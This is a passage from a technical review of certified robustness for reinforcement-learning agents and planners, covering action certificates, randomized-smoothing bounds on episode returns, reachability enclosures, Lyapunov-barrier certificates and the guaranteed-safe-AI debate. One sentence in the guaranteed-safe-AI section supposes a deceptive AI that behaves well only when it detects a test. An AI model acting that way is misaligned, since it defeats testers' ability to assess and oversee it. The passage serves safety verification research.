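Zhang and colleagues used such bounds to measure an agent's *action certification rate*, the share of its actions during play that no allowed perturbation can change. They tested Atari agents against an adversary who could change every pixel by one grey level (1/255 of its range). The rate was zero for standard agents and for agents trained under attack.

The share of actions that the bounds certified was also zero for agents trained with a penalty on perturbations, found by a gradient attack, that change the top-rated action. On Pong, attack lowered the standard agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. The agent trained with the penalty scored 21 with and without the attack, so it may have been robust, but the bounds were too loose to prove it. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on the relaxation's own bounds, which favours networks whose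 bounds are tight.

A classifier whose answer fails certification can flag it for a person to check, but an agent still has to act. Everett and colleagues therefore use the bounds to choose the action. For each action $a$, their method computes a certified lower bound on the rating over every state $s$ within the error limit of the observation, and takes the action for which this bound is highest:

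$$a^\star=\arg\max_a\ \underline Q(a),\qquad \underline Q(a)\le\min_{s\,\in\,\text{allowed states}}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a robot rates driving straight on at 10 and slowing down at 7. If a pedestrian stood slightly closer than the sensor reports, driving on could rate as low as −20, but slowing down would still rate at least 5, so the robot slows down. Everett and colleagues tested this way of choosing actions on simulated pedestrians, a pole-balancing task and Pong, where it made the agents more robust to noise and attacks. The user can set a separate error limit for each input because positions and angles have different scales.

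The bound applies to the network's rating of an action, not to the action's true value. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) makes this criticism of an earlier version of the method. If the network overrates driving on wherever the pedestrian is, the certified lower bound is also too high.

### Why certified actions do not add up to a certified episode

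If bounds certify every action in an episode, the attack changes none of them and the return (the total reward) stays the same. A single uncertified step removes this guarantee, because a different action may lead to states that the original run never visited and that have no certificates. If 99% of actions are certified, a run of 100 steps contains one uncertified step on average.

Long runs almost always contain a step where the two best ratings are nearly equal. *CAMP in the Odyssey* reports the smallest gap between them in 10,000 games of CartPole, the pole-balancing task. It was zero for agents trained in the usual way with noisy observations, and at most about 0.0002 for agents trained specifically to widen the gap. Many of these near-ties may be harmless. In Pong, for example, the agent's move hardly matters when the ball is far from its paddle, but a certificate for single actions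 doesn't account for this.

Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the total loss that allows actions to change. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in a state and in any allowed perturbation of it. The attack then lowers the value of any state by at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}D$. But no two values can differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 1%. For a policy that always takes the top-rated action, $D$ is either 0 or 1, so one state in which the action can change makes the bound useless.

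Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, instead follow every run that the attack could cause. They average each action's rating over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in the observation, and let the policy act on the averages. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two best averages on a scale from 0 to 1, no perturbation shorter than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

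can change the action. With averages of 0.6 and 0.5 and $\sigma=0.1$, the radius is about 0.013. More noise has two opposite effects, since it increases $\sigma$ but usually brings the averages closer together.

The same formula gives the radius at which the third-best action becomes possible, then the fourth, and so on. The method builds a tree of all possible runs at a given attack size and takes the lowest return in it as the certified return. This works only in a deterministic environment. If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps, the tree can have over a million branches, although pruning and stored results reduce the work. On Pong, the method certified a return above zero only for small amounts of noise and small attacks.

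### Certifying the whole episode with noise

Kumar and colleagues certify the return directly, without requiring any single action to stay the same. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before it acts. The adversary has a total budget $B$ for the episode and can divide it among the steps in any way, as long as its perturbations $\delta_t$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{\lVert\delta_1\rVert^2+\lVert\delta_2\rVert^2+\dots}\;\le\;B$$

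If the noisy agent reaches a certain return with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it still reaches that return with a probability of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose $p=0.95$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $B=0.5$. A standard normal distribution has 95% of its probability below 1.645. The budget equals one standard deviation of the noise, so we subtract 1 from 1.645 to get 0.645. The distribution has 74% of its probability below that value, so the agent still reaches the return at least 74% of the time.

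The reasoning resembles the isoperimetric argument about rare failures. An attack that doesn't depend on the noise shifts the noise's bell curve by at most $B$. Among all sets of successes with a probability of 95%, one with a flat boundary loses the most probability when the curve shifts straight towards that boundary. The guarantee assumes only that failures are rare when the agent acts on noisy observations, and it holds regardless of how they cluster or how far away they are.

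Solving the formula for $B$ gives the *certified radius*, the largest budget at which a chosen level of success is still guaranteed. In the example, the radius is 0.82 for a success rate of at least 50% and 0.18 for at least 90%.

Small failure rates can grow by large factors. With $B=\sigma$, a failure rate of one in 10,000 can rise to about one in 300, and one in a million to about one in 11,000. An engineer also has to establish the original rate by testing, and establishing a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean episodes.

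Long episodes weaken the guarantee if the adversary has a fixed allowance for each step, because the total budget then grows with the square root of the number of steps. An allowance of 0.05 per step gives a total of 0.5 after 100 steps, and therefore the same 74% guarantee. The guarantee falls to 36% after 400 steps and 6% after 1,000. Kumar and colleagues report that their certificates for Pong do not scale with the length of the game. Their main test used a version that ends after one point, or about 100 steps.

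More noise doesn't always improve the guarantee, because it also makes the agent's observations less informative. Doubling the noise in the example to $\sigma=1$ helps only if the agent still succeeds more than 87% of the time without an attack.

When returns can take many values, the method estimates the probability of exceeding each possible value, applies the formula to each probability and adds up the results to bound the average return. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the statistical margin on each probability is 1.4 percentage points. A measured probability of 95% therefore counts as 93.6%, which lowers the guarantee from 74% to 70%.

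For some attack budgets in CartPole and one-point Pong, the noisy agents' certified average return under any attack within the budget was higher than the return of undefended agents under one actual attack. The noisy agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

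### Why an adapting attacker needs a new proof

The formula had already been proved for image classifiers, where the attacker chooses a perturbation before the defender draws the noise. The perturbation therefore shifts the centre of the noisy image's bell curve without changing its shape.

During an episode, the attacker can watch how the agent responds to earlier noise. It might attack the second observation only if the first noise hasn't already caused a mistake. The total disturbance over the two steps then doesn't follow a shifted bell curve, because the attack shifts only part of the distribution. The proof for classifiers compares two bell curves of the same shape, so it doesn't apply here.

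Kumar and colleagues close this gap in three steps:

1. They replace an attacker that makes random choices with one that makes none. Some outcome of the random choices is at least as damaging as the average, so an attacker that always follows that outcome is at least as strong.
2. They prove that no adapting attacker can push the probability of success below the worst case for a much simpler attack, which spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.
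3. The simple attack doesn't depend on earlier noise. This leaves two bell curves of the same shape, and the old formula follows.

The bound is exact for a specially constructed environment and policy. Adapting may help an attacker in a particular game, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee requires the attacker to choose each perturbation before seeing the noise for that step, because otherwise it could cancel the noise.

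### How the later methods compare

The methods differ in how tight a bound they prove. The table compares three of them on the same case, with 95% success without an attack, noise of 0.5 and a total budget of 0.5. The figures are calculated from the published formulas and leave out sampling error.

| Basis of the bound | Guaranteed success under attack |
|---|---|
| Largest possible slope of the average return (Wu and colleagues) | 15% |
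| Total variation distance (*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*) | 57% |
| Shifted bell curves (Kumar and colleagues) | 74% |

Wu and colleagues also give a tighter bound for percentiles. In this case, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of returns without an attack.

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) treats certification as an optimisation problem. A limited attack can change the probabilities of the possible runs only by a limited statistical distance, and the method finds the lowest average return within that distance. It uses 1,000 episodes to solve the problem and 10,000 more to calculate a bound with 99% confidence. With a suitable choice of distance, it also covers attacks measured by the sum of absolute changes or by the number of actions changed.

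Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than Kumar and colleagues, especially on the Atari game Freeway with large budgets, but the bound from Kumar and colleagues is exact in the worst case, even for average returns. If the return depends only on the first noise value and rises steadily with it, the simple attack achieves the bound at every level of return at once. A valid method that uses the same data can therefore improve on the bound only in how it handles sampling error and the spacing of the return levels.

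*CAMP in the Odyssey* improves the policy instead of the proof. It trains one network to predict values in the usual way and a second to imitate the first while widening the gap between its own two highest ratings. The largest improvement was on a version of CartPole where the agent sees five frames at a time. There, with noise of 0.4, the certified return was twice that of ordinary training with noise for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains on Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most environments. The method works only with a fixed list of actions.

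The September 2026 paper on risk-sensitive bounds addresses the problem that an average can hide a few disastrous episodes. It replaces the average return with

$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right],\qquad \beta<0$$

where $R$ is the return and a more negative $\beta$ gives bad episodes more weight. If an agent gets 1 in 95% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.95, but the formula gives 0.92 for $\beta=-1$ and 0.58 for $\beta=-5$.

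Training with moderate risk aversion raised the certified bounds, even when the test used the ordinary average, but too much risk aversion lowered them. In the Lunar Lander task, the bounds improved as $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from a simulated maintenance problem, where the risk-averse policy repairs a machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the machine's condition is less likely to change the decision. Very early repairs, however, cost too much.

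The proof assumes that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. This assumption does not weaken the result for budgets measured by Euclidean length or by the sum of absolute changes, because Kumar and colleagues proved that no other attacker with the same budget can do more damage in the worst case.

| Method | Environments | Noise and budgets | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | CartPole, one-point Pong, Freeway, Mountain Car | Total budget per episode | Certified returns above the attacked returns of undefended agents in CartPole and Pong |
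| Wu and colleagues | CartPole, Highway, Pong, Freeway | Budget per step; noise up to 1 suits Freeway, 0.01 to 0.03 suits Pong | Freeway far easier to certify than Pong |
| Mu and colleagues | CartPole, Freeway, Mountain Car | Total budget, measured in three ways | Higher certified returns on Freeway; first certificate for changed actions |
| *CAMP in the Odyssey* | CartPole, Highway, Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist | Noise 0.2 to 1 in CartPole, 0.4 to 2 in Highway, 0.05 and 0.1 in Atari games | Certified return up to twice as high |
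| *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* | Lunar Lander, CartPole, machine maintenance | Noise 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5; total budgets up to 1 | Moderate risk aversion in training helps |

The budgets for Atari games are very small. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, the clearest gains on Freeway are for total budgets between 0.15 and 0.4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can change one pixel in one frame by 40% of its range, or all 7,056 pixels in one frame by about one grey level each. Either change uses up the budget for the whole game.

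### The cost of exact answers

Relaxations and noise give up some precision, whereas an exact method would find the true minimum of the gap over all allowed inputs. Each undecided ReLU splits the problem into two cases, one where it outputs zero and one where it passes its input on, so $k$ undecided ReLUs can produce up to $2^k$ cases. The standard network for Atari games has about 21,600 ReLUs, and if an attack leaves only 100 of them undecided, there may be $10^{30}$ cases to check.

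Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would also solve every other problem in NP quickly, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists. This is a worst-case result, so exact tools can still succeed on a particular network, especially if the input range is small enough that few ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

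Relaxations avoid the explosion of cases by accepting loose bounds. Everett and colleagues report that the method they build on can check a small digit classifier on one image in under 200 milliseconds, and Zhang and colleagues say an efficient relaxation takes a constant multiple of the computation needed to run the network. Adding noise also avoids the explosion, because the proof doesn't depend on the network's internals and so works for a network of any size. However, the engineer has to run thousands of episodes and gets only statistical confidence.

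### Small changes to observations, large changes to plans

These proofs cover small changes to what a policy observes, whereas a planner's search can consider any plan. A policy's choice can also be bad even if these small changes don't alter it.

The certificate for whole episodes includes the planner's own errors, because the probability $p$ comes from running the agent in the real environment. If a planner selects a flawed plan in 5% of episodes, $p$ is at most 0.95. But the proof only limits how much an attacker can add to those failures, so the certificate's evidence about the planner's own errors comes entirely from those test runs.

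The certificate for changed actions comes closer to covering errors in a planner's own ratings, since a flawed plan also consists of wrong actions. But it assumes that an attacker changes a limited number of actions in an otherwise good run, while a planner chooses every action by search.

Bound propagation works for any input to a network, including an action. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a value function for one of their attacks. They penalized the largest change in the value function's rating within a small box around each recorded action, for example 0.05 in each direction for actions scaled from 0 to 1. An engineer could use the same technique to bound a planner's predicted cost over a region of plans.

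The bounds could be used to rule out a region. Suppose they prove that every plan in the region has a predicted cost above 3, and the search has found a plan with a predicted cost of 2. A planner that returns its lowest-cost candidate will never return a plan from that region. This helps if the engineer already knows the region is dangerous. CEM returns an average of its best candidates, so the engineer would also have to check that the average lies outside the region.

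To show that the ratings in a region are *right*, the engineer needs information from outside the model. Let $\hat C(a)$ be the predicted cost of a plan and $C(a)$ its true cost, and suppose the engineer has executed one plan $a_0$. For every other plan $a$ in the region,

$$|\hat C(a)-C(a)|\;\le\;|\hat C(a_0)-C(a_0)|+|\hat C(a)-\hat C(a_0)|+|C(a)-C(a_0)|$$

The engineer measures the first term by executing $a_0$, and bound propagation bounds the second. The third term is how much the true cost varies within the region, which no analysis of the network can bound. Near the door in the Wall task, a slight change of direction can turn a successful plan into a collision, so the third term may be large even in a tiny region. Bounding it requires a description of how the world responds to actions, as does calculating reachable sets.

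The number of regions is another obstacle. Boxes that extend 0.05 in each direction divide each coordinate into ten parts. A single movement on a flat floor has two coordinates, so 100 boxes cover every possibility. A plan of 25 movements has 50 coordinates and would need $10^{50}$ boxes. Bounds on ratings are therefore practical for single actions with few coordinates, or for a planner that may search only near plans that someone has already executed. Even then, the region must be small enough for the bounds to stay tight after the world model runs once per predicted step.

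## What can be proved about a plan carried out in the world?

An engineer who has equations for how the world responds to each action, with a limit on how wrong they can be, can prove much more than an analysis of the planner's network allows. The most direct method is reachability analysis. The reachable set contains every state that the system can get to from a given set of starting states under bounded disturbance. It is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so the analysis encloses it in simpler shapes:

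1. Enclose the starting states in a box.
2. Bound the actions that the controller could take from any state in the box.
3. Push the box and these actions through the equations of motion, add the largest allowed disturbance, and enclose the result in a new box.
4. Check whether the new box overlaps any unsafe state. If it doesn't, return to step 2 with the new box.

If no box overlaps an unsafe state, no run, however improbable, can enter one during the steps the boxes cover. An overlap is inconclusive, because a box usually contains some states that the system can't reach.

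### Why enclosures grow

Suppose a robot on a line starts within 1 metre of its target, with a wall 2 metres from the target on each side. At position $x$, measured from the target, its controller commands a movement of $-0.5x$, and a disturbance $w$ shifts the robot by up to 0.1 metres in either direction. The next position is $x-0.5x+w=0.5x+w$, so the robot's greatest possible distance from the target shrinks towards 0.2 metres.

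By contrast, a tool that bounds position and movement separately records only that the position lies between −1 and 1 and the movement between −0.5 and 0.5. It then has to include a robot at 1 that moves another 0.5 metres away from the target, a move this controller would never command. The bound on position grows by more than half at every step and passes the wall after two steps.

| Step | True greatest distance | Position and movement bounded separately | Dependence kept, with slack of 0.05 |
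|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 8.91 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 69.0 | 0.30 |

The last column is for a tool that keeps $x$ in the formula, as a linear relaxation does. A real controller network is not exactly linear, so the column allows for bounds on the network's output that are loose by 0.05 metres.

Some of the growth in uncertainty is real, and no better tool can remove it. If the robot carried out a fixed list of movements without checking its position, nothing would correct the disturbances. The uncertainty in its position would grow by 0.1 metres per step, and after ten steps it could have reached the wall.

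### Enclosures fast enough for a planner

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, present a tool called DiffReach that a planner can run while it searches. It describes each enclosure with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. In the simplest version, the state lies in

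$$c + Az + I$$

where $z$ stands for the starting state and the time, the matrix $A$ records how each coordinate depends on them, and $I$ is the interval.

Bound propagation through a network gives linear lower and upper bounds on its output. Shen and Chou force both bounds to have the same slope. The output then lies within a linear function plus an interval, which is again a Taylor model, so DiffReach can pass enclosures back and forth between equations and networks. Earlier tools converted the enclosure to a plain box at each handover and lost the dependence between coordinates, as in the middle column of the table. DiffReach also keeps every polynomial to a fixed size, which lets a graphics processor handle many candidate plans at once.

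The planner samples action sequences, much as CEM does, and computes an enclosure for each one. It then ranks the candidates by

$$\text{predicted cost} + K\max(0,\,-G)$$

where $G$ is negative if the enclosure overlaps an unsafe region or is too large, and $K$ sets the strength of the penalty. A candidate with an unsafe enclosure can still win if its predicted cost is low enough. For a certificate, the engineer has to add a final check that rejects any such plan, and give the robot something safe to do when no candidate passes.

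In the largest test, six simulated quadrotors flew for two seconds while spring-like forces pulled them towards the centre of the group. Their joint state has 72 coordinates. DiffReach computed the enclosure in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position coordinates, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as large as the region covered by 100,000 sampled runs. Samples can only underestimate the reachable set, so the enclosure was on average at most 1.37 times as large as the true set in those coordinates.

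The results depend heavily on the system and the horizon. For an arm with ten joints, the enclosure of the hand's position was nearly twice as wide as the sampled region, and still about 1.5 times as wide after the tool split the starting set into 512 parts. When Shen and Chou ran a quadrotor controller for five times the usual horizon, 42% of the enclosures became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight reduced this to 24%.

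When disturbances were large, planning with enclosures succeeded more often than ordinary planning at flying a quadrotor past an obstacle and at pushing a T-shaped block around a forbidden area. A real robot arm also pushed the block, with the planner running about ten times a second.

Shen and Chou also train the world model to give small enclosures. The training penalty favours models in which small differences between starting states die out, whether or not they do so in reality, so a small enclosure is not in itself evidence that the model is accurate. In these tests, however, the trained models still predicted well, and their enclosures stayed close to samples from the true system.

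### Verifying the controller that follows the plan

Many newer planners are generative models that produce a whole path from an image or a written instruction. These planners have millions of parameters, while tools for verifying networks in a control loop handle a few hundred neurons. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, therefore verify a small controller that follows the planner's path, rather than the planner itself. They treat one proposed path as a fixed list of points. The controller, typically a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons, compares the robot's state with the next few points and steers towards them. The proof covers only this controller, the equations of motion and the fixed path.

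If the enclosures avoid every obstacle for all 100 steps and the last enclosure lies inside the goal, the path goes into a library. In service, the planner proposes a new path and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. With deterministic dynamics, about $\ln(1/\alpha)/p$ sampled paths are enough to include a close match with probability $1-\alpha$, where $p$ is the chance that one sample is close and verifiable. For $p=10\%$ and a probability of 95%, that is 30 paths.

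Verification takes too long to run in the control loop:

| System | Motion described by | Time to verify one path |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | Equations | 101 seconds |
| Ground robot | Learned model | 52 seconds |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane, 6 coordinates | Equations | 123 seconds on average |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane, 6 coordinates | Learned model | 60 seconds on average |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions, 12 coordinates | Equations | 2,153 seconds |

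Checking a stored set of enclosures against new obstacles takes only about 0.12 seconds.

A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path, proposed 126 paths for the planar quadcopter. Of these, 78.5% were safe when carried out directly and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. For 108 paths from a related kind of model, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. When a vision-language model planned for the ground robot, only 16% of 50 tracked paths were safe. With verification, all the paths used in the three cases are proved safe, because the method discards every path it can't verify and substitutes one it can.

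This certificate needs no assumption about how rare or clustered flawed plans are, because the robot never follows an unverified path. In one test of the planar quadcopter, a million random simulations of a path near an obstacle produced seven collisions. With 300,000 simulations, a tester would have had about a 12% chance of seeing none. The enclosure overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected the path. Nath and colleagues say that the overlap certifies the potential for a collision, but only the simulations prove that one can happen.

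### Functions that fall along every run

Enclosures accumulate slack because each one starts from the last. Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid this by reducing the question to a single step. A *Lyapunov function* gives each state a number, like an energy, that falls at every step until the system reaches its goal. A *barrier function* gives every unsafe state a number above some threshold and every starting state a number below it, in such a way that no step can cross the threshold. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, use one function $V$ for both purposes. It has a lower limit and satisfies three conditions, with $\alpha>\beta$ and $\varepsilon>0$:

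- $V(x)\le\beta$ for every starting state.
- $V(x)\ge\alpha$ for every unsafe state.
- $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in one step from any state outside the goal where $V(x)\le\beta$.

The value along a run starts at or below $\beta$ and only decreases, so the run never reaches an unsafe state. The value can't decrease forever, so the run must reach the goal.

For the robot on the line, the distance $|x|$ is such a function. Let the goal be any position within 0.3 metres of the target. Outside the goal, each step halves the distance and the disturbance adds back at most 0.1 metres, so the distance falls by at least 0.05 metres. A robot that starts 1 metre away therefore reaches the goal within 14 steps. It actually takes at most three, but proving the looser bound required checking only one step from each state.

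For harder systems, engineers train a network to serve as $V$. A verifier then searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions, adds it to the training data, and training resumes. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists, or when time runs out.

The ordinary version assumes that the equations of motion are exact. Wang, Wu and Singh require $V$ to fall for every next state within a distance $\delta$ of the predicted one. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a function that falls by $\varepsilon$ under the exact equations tolerates any error

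$$\delta < \frac{\varepsilon}{L}$$

For the robot on the line, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $L=1$, so the certificate still holds if the additional error per step is less than 0.05 metres. Training can enlarge this margin by limiting how steep $V$ is or by adversarially perturbing the predicted next states.

On a simulated pendulum, the best of these methods raised the largest provable $\delta$ from 0.0015 to 0.0084. In a docking task with four state coordinates, the largest provable $\delta$ rose from 0.0094 to 0.0172. When an attacker chose errors of up to 0.01 on the pendulum, the success rate rose from 39% to between 69% and 89%, depending on the method. Random errors of up to 0.05 caused no failures with any controller, including the ordinary one, so testing with random errors would not have shown a difference between them.

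The certificate covers any error that shifts the next state by at most $\delta$, but not errors in the controller's estimate of the present state. The tolerance is also the same everywhere, although a learned model is usually less accurate in unfamiliar situations.

These proofs cover small systems, but related methods handle larger ones. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train each controller together with a region that the system provably never leaves, for systems with more than 50 state coordinates.

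### When the equations are learned

A proof about a learned model holds in the world only if the model's error stays within the assumed bound in every state the planner reaches. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) makes this dependence explicit in a system called CAROL. CAROL learns a world model and a policy together, and proves a lower bound on the policy's total reward when an attacker perturbs its observations. At each step, it encloses all the observations the attacker could produce, the actions that follow and the resulting states, and widens the enclosure by the model's measured error.

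In the simplest example, the state starts at 1 and the policy's action equals the observed state. The next state is the current state plus the action and random noise that averages zero, and the reward is the same sum. Without an attack, the total reward over two steps averages 6. If the attacker can shift each observation by 0.5, the enclosures give a proven lower bound of 4 on that average.

With a learned model, the guarantee has two deductions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true reward under the worst attack satisfies

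$$R \;\ge\; \hat R \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance}}{\delta N}} \;-\; \left[1-(1-\delta_E)^T\right]C$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average lower bound over $N$ sampled runs, $T$ is the number of steps, and $C$ is a constant. The model's error exceeds its measured bound with probability $\delta_E$. In the experiments $\delta_E$ was 10%, so the bracketed term is 65% after 10 steps and 88% after 20. The published certified rewards are values of $\hat R$ with neither deduction applied.

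Even so, the bounds became weak after 10 steps for a simulated four-legged robot (Ant) and after 20 for a running one (HalfCheetah), with attacks of only 1/255. The policies did much better in practice than their certificates guaranteed. Under a stronger attack, CAROL's average reward on Ant fell only from 5,697 to 5,362, while that of the standard method it builds on fell from 4,052 to 406.

The model's error is easier to handle with reachability than it was with the safe horizon. The safe-horizon formula counted a near miss as a complete miss, but an enclosure measures error as a distance, so a prediction that is off by a centimetre counts as an error of one centimetre. The error bound also has to hold only inside the enclosures. If it holds in the first one, the true state lies in the second, and so on to the end of the plan. An engineer with a library of verified paths therefore knows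 where to test the model, whereas a planner that may choose any plan could take the system anywhere.

The bound on the error usually comes from samples. Extending it to a whole region requires assuming that the error changes smoothly between test points. This is an assumption about the world, and it fails where, for example, a robot touches a door frame. Testing ten values of each coordinate also takes $10^{12}$ tests for a system with 12 state coordinates, before counting its actions.

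The alternative is to bound how often the error is too large. In a footnote to the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) calculate what this implies. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe on the model is safe in the world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

after $n$ steps. To keep the risk over 50 steps below one in 10,000, $\epsilon$ has to be about two in a million. By the rule for tests without a failure, that takes about 1.5 million clean tests of the model's predictions.

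Those tests must also use the states and actions that the planner selects. If its search raised the rate of excessive errors to 1% per step, the proof's premise would fail in up to 39% of 50-step plans. Searching among verified plans can favor such errors, because a plan can pass the check either by being safe or by passing through states where the model wrongly predicts safety.

Shen and Chou say that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and they suggest adding error bounds from conformal prediction. But conformal prediction requires the calibration data to be exchangeable with the data seen in operation. Nath and colleagues, who include Chou, point out that data from a feedback controller often violate this requirement. The method Nath and colleagues propose assumes that the engineer knows the largest disturbance in advance.

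The faulty Wall model shows how a proof could mislead. It predicted half the true change in position, so its enclosures would have surrounded places where the agent wasn't going.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of proof from robots to advanced AI in general. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box. Certified path tracking has the same structure on a small scale.

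The main argument for the proposal is that tests can't support high confidence in a powerful system. Testers may miss failures that an attacker later finds, and a deceptive system may behave well only when it detects a test. Using powerful AI would also change the conditions it operates in, making past tests less representative. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory.

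The proposal grades world models by how much safety they would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect, like those in most learned planners, is at level 1 of 5. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model, and level 4 requires a proof that the model follows from the laws of physics. Specifications have a separate scale, which ranges from human judges' intuitions at level 1 to a complete account of everything people might want at level 7.

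Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified that bugs would not cause the Perseverance lander's software to fail, but their proof did not cover whether the lander would land safely on Mars. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

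Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a model would have to represent the human body. In 2022 an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly notes in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

Supporters answer that some of these demands go beyond what the proposal requires. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow a stated probability of harm. One of the position paper's co-authors adds that nobody proposed to predict which DNA sequences are dangerous. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. That restriction is feasible, whereas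 the prediction is impossible, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

Nora Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the most important reply, which is that a model doesn't have to be exact because it can set limits on a quantity instead. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. If the model is right, a proof that covers everything it allows also covers the real system. Ammann also proposes monitoring the system in service and switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the model.

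One critic in the discussion of Ammann's post considers it absurd to claim that such models can be both true and tight enough to prove anything useful. This critic had been offered co-authorship of the position paper. Another critic asks what limits would describe human psychology.

The central disagreement is over what can be proved about a plan carried out in the world, and reachability results bear on it directly. For machines with known mechanics, it is possible to compute useful enclosures, which are sets guaranteed to contain every state the machine could reach, over a few seconds, even with 72 coordinates. Over longer horizons, many enclosures become infinite and prove nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as able to do anything within a set of possible behaviours. Fewer plans will pass as that set grows, and no published example for an AI that advises or persuades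 people uses a set broad enough to be realistic but narrow enough to let useful plans pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex. First, they argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough to model. This doesn't show that the world is predictable enough for verification, because a verifier has to bound the effects of every plan it approves, whereas an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one. Second, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer such models when they exist, but it doesn't make them easier to build.

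### Machine-written proofs

The best-funded attempt to realise the proposal has since changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) ran the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple. In November 2025, ARIA said it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning part. It also widened the tool-building part, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to cover areas that include software and hardware verification. The revised *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes a toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce verified software and other verified products. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first major application is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

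Writing such proofs by hand is slow. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years. ARIA expects AI agents to produce verified software much faster, and cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. For controllers, *LLM2Cert* (2026) has language models write certificates that a solver or the proof checker Lean then verifies. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, and because each certificate is checked, the model that wrote it doesn't have to be trustworthy.

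Machine-written proofs can remove much of the labour that has been a strong practical objection to formal methods. They help less with learned planners, because software is unusually well suited to proof. A program's text and the rules of its language define what it will do, provided the hardware works, and a property such as "never reads outside its own memory" is easy to state. For a plan carried out in the world, someone still has to measure how inaccurate the equations of motion are.

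Someone also has to choose the right property to prove. An AI could prove that a planner's code implements the cross-entropy method correctly, but on the Wall task that proof would still hold for every search that ended on a flawed plan. Similarly, a proof that a robot avoids all obstacles depends on which objects are listed as obstacles. In one hardware test by Nath and colleagues, the robot was meant to drive over a food item and avoid everything else, but the equations of motion don't distinguish the food from the other objects.

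## What does reliability engineering add?

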